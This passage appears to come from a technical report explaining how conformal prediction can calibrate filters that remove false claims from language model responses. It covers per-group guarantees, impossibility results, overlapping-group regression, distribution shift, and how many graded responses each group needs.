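Web search helped most with research and medical questions, but it made Opus slightly worse on coding and GPT-5.2 slightly worse on legal cases. Among the three fields scored by claim, Opus did worst in medicine without search and in law with it. An evaluator therefore can't assume that topics' error rates, or even their ranking, will stay the same when a system gains web access.

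Error rates also vary with a response's position in the conversation. In the fields that required citations, error rates rose in later turns, and 3% to 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared. In coding, error rates fell, perhaps because users' requests became narrower. A rate measured on first responses would therefore underestimate errors in later responses in law and overestimate them in coding.

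### Why no useful guarantee can hold for every prompt

Ideally, the risk would be below the target for every possible prompt. Vovk proved in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, that only useless bounds can guarantee this without further assumptions. For predictions of a number, such as a change in blood pressure, Barber and colleagues state that a method that is valid for every input, whatever the distribution of the data, must give ranges of infinite average length.

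*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a version for any kind of answer. If a method has an error probability of at most α for every input and every distribution, it must include each possible answer with probability at least 1 − α. The theorem assumes that any exact input has zero probability of recurring, a reasonable approximation for long prompts.

For a claim filter, a possible "answer" is any way of labelling the claims true or false, including labelling them all false. Only an empty output is consistent with that labelling. At a 10% target, the filter would therefore have to delete all the claims at least 90% of the time, even from responses with no errors.

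Calibration data can't show how a model behaves on prompts that were never sampled. If a model invents everything it writes about one village, and the village is too obscure to appear among the calibration prompts, the data will look the same as if the model knew the village well. A filter that must be valid in both cases has to treat every claim about the village as invented.

We could settle for a guarantee that covers every group above a certain size. Barber and colleagues show that if the overall risk is at most αδ, the risk is at most α in any group that makes up at least a share δ of prompts. Guaranteeing a risk of at most 10% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of prompts requires an overall risk of at most 1%, because all the failures could fall in one such group. They also prove that no method can do much better if it must cover every possible group of that size. A claim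 filter would usually have to delete most of the text to meet such a strict target.

### Guarantees for chosen groups

Evaluators can get stronger guarantees by naming the groups in advance. The simplest method is group-wise calibration, which sets a separate cut-off for each group using only that group's graded responses. Noh and colleagues use it with their product of claim scores and prove that the guarantee holds within each group. The guarantee then also holds when the mix of prompts changes. If the risk is at most 10% for common prompts and at most 10% for rare ones, it is at most 10% for any mix of the two.

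Groups often overlap. For example, a prompt about an obscure chemist belongs to both the group for scientists and the group for obscure people. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) allows for this by giving each group a number and setting a prompt's cut-off to the sum of the numbers for its groups.

They find these numbers by quantile regression. For a 10% target, the regression penalizes a cut-off that is too low for a calibration response nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. When the total penalty is at its minimum, no small change to any group's number can reduce it. This happens when about 10% of each group's responses need a higher cut-off than they get, so the risk is close to 10% in every group. As in ordinary conformal calibration, the new response is included as one of the examples.

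Cherian and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5-Turbo's biographies of 8,516 people, divided into five groups by how often readers had viewed each person's Wikipedia page. The goal was at most three false claims per biography. When they used a single cut-off, the failure rate varied with the person's popularity. The new method's failure rate was close to the target in all five groups, because it kept more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones.

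They also let the target vary with the prompt. When they asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, an ordinary filter with a 90% target deleted nearly all of the response. Their system kept almost all of it and reported a 63% probability that what remained contained no false claims. The system had learned from separate data which probability would usually let it keep at least 70% of the claims. On medical questions, the reported probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85%. The method guarantees that these probabilities are accurate within each chosen group. For example, among responses given a probability between 70% and 80%, the share without false claims matches the average reported probability.

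Noh and colleagues object that a varying target is unsuitable for high-stakes uses. In their test on biographies, the adaptive system kept 26% of claims, and 72% of its outputs were free of errors. Their own method, with a fixed 90% target, kept 28% of claims and met the target. The objection is strong when a system acts on its output automatically. But a reader who sees a rating of 63% at least knows to check the response.

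The guarantee of Cherian and colleagues' method also holds only for the groups that the evaluator builds into the regression. When Noh and colleagues ran the method with a fixed 80% target, 76% of responses to one type of medical question were free of errors, compared with 84% and 85% for the other two types. They attribute the gap to the method's features, which didn't capture the differences between the types.

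*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need to know a prompt's group. A small neural network uses a numerical summary of the prompt to predict the cut-off that such prompts usually need. The system divides the claim scores by this prediction and calibrates a single cut-off on the scaled scores.

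The table shows the share of Gemma-3 12B's responses with no false claims after filtering, for four of the eight categories tested. The target was 80%.

| Category | One cut-off | Separate cut-offs | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65% | 80% | 81% |
| Events | 74% | 79% | 78% |
| Inventions | 86% | 79% | 80% |
| Movies | 88% | 80% | 80% |

Across the eight categories, the average distance from the target was 6.5 percentage points with one cut-off, 0.5 with separate cut-offs and 0.9 with the adaptive method. The adaptive method's formal guarantee holds only on average over prompts, so its accuracy within categories is an experimental result that may not hold elsewhere.

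The improvement didn't require removing more claims overall. Separate cut-offs raised the share of claims removed from 81% to 88% for artworks, but lowered it from 88% to 82% for inventions. But every method removed most of the claims, and the adaptive method kept fewer than five per response on average.

### When new prompts differ from the calibration prompts

Group-wise guarantees still hold when the sizes of the groups change, but not when the prompts or responses within them change. Noh and colleagues calibrated their filter on easier medical questions and tested it on harder ones. With an 80% target, the share of error-free outputs fell to between 65% and 77% in the three risk groups. They then resampled the calibration questions to match the test questions more closely, which brought the shares to between 75% and 84%. This resampling requires examples of the new prompts, and it slightly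 lowered the share in one group.

Changing the model can also invalidate a cut-off. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* reports a test in which a filter was calibrated on claims from GPT-4 and then applied to responses from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. The share of error-free outputs could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. In another test, the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and the filter again missed its target. Adding enough of these false claims to the calibration set fixed the problem, but the filter then left many more responses empty.

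The guarantee may not hold even for the same model if its settings change. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight models on tasks with a fixed list of possible answers. They varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and quantization, which stores its weights less precisely. Tests with unchanged settings could substantially overstate how often the guarantee held after a change. Fan and colleagues found that error rates hardly depended on temperature in their tests, but a cut-off also depends on the scores, which can shift even if the error rate doesn't.

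Li found an extreme case of this by calibrating the network-traffic classifiers on one dataset and running them on the other, in both directions. In all twelve tests, the sets of possible labels missed the true label for all 2,000 cases, although the model's single best guess was correct up to 78% of the time.

The models had given their answers probabilities close to 100% on familiar traffic, so calibration had set a very high threshold for including a label. In one test, a label needed a probability of 98.8% to be included, but the true label never received more than 86.6%, and nearly all the sets were empty.

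Li's result shows that high accuracy on new data doesn't mean an old cut-off still works, and this is also true for prose. The 100% failure rate doesn't carry over to prose, because an empty set of labels counts as a miss, while a response with no claims left counts as free of errors. If confidence dropped as much for a claim filter, the filter would delete almost everything and still meet its target.

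The danger for prose is a shift in the opposite direction, where false claims on a new topic score higher than those in the calibration data. Li notes that a sudden rise in empty sets signals a problem without new labels. A filter that lets through too many false claims would produce no such signal, so evaluators have to grade some of its new responses.

### Choosing the groups

When a group is too broad, its average hides the topics where the bound fails. A single cut-off for all eight of Rubashevskii and colleagues' categories held for close to 80% of responses on average, but failed for more than a third of the responses about artworks. Useful groups separate prompts with different error rates, using information available before the system releases a response. The evidence suggests dividing prompts by subject, by how well known the subject is, by access to web search and by position in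 the conversation.

A subject's obscurity matters most when a model has partial knowledge of it. In a separate test of short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models hallucinated more often about obscure artworks and papers than about invented ones, which they more often declined to discuss. Prompts about invented subjects are therefore a poor substitute for prompts about obscure real ones.

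A group that is too narrow has too few graded responses to calibrate a cut-off. If each group has its own cut-off, each needs the usual minimum number of graded responses (9 for a 10% target, 19 for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target). A cut-off based on only the minimum may still be much too low. The table shows how often this happens with a 10% target, assuming the evaluator draws prompts independently from the group.

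| Graded responses in the group | Chance that the group's risk is above 15% | Chance that it is above 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 23% | 13% |
| 19 | 20% | 8% |
| 49 | 12% | 2% |
| 99 | 6% | 0.3% |

About 100 graded responses per group is therefore a sensible minimum for a 10% target, or about 800 for eight categories. Small test sets also make it hard to confirm that the cut-offs work. Rubashevskii and colleagues had 300 responses per category but used only about 90 for testing, and each category's measured share of error-free responses varied by about five percentage points between random splits.

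Random sampling takes many samples to find enough members of a rare group. In Cherian and colleagues' data, people whose pages had fewer than 100 views in a month made up 1.5% of the total, so an evaluator would need about 6,600 random biographies to get 99 of them. Picking 99 at random from within the group is much less work, and it is valid when each group has a separate cut-off, because each cut-off depends only on its own group.

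Combining several divisions multiplies the number of groups. Eight subjects, five levels of popularity and two settings for web search give 80 combinations, which would need about 8,000 graded responses at 100 per combination. Cherian and colleagues' regression could cover the same divisions with 15 overlapping groups. Its guarantee would apply to artworks and to little-known subjects, but not specifically to little-known artworks.

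Evaluators should fix the groups before they see which calibration responses failed, because groups chosen to fit those results can make the filter look safer than it is. If a group has too few examples, merging it with an easier one would hide its risk. Using the cut-off from the hardest group with enough data is safer, although this removes more true claims and still fails if the small group is harder than that one.
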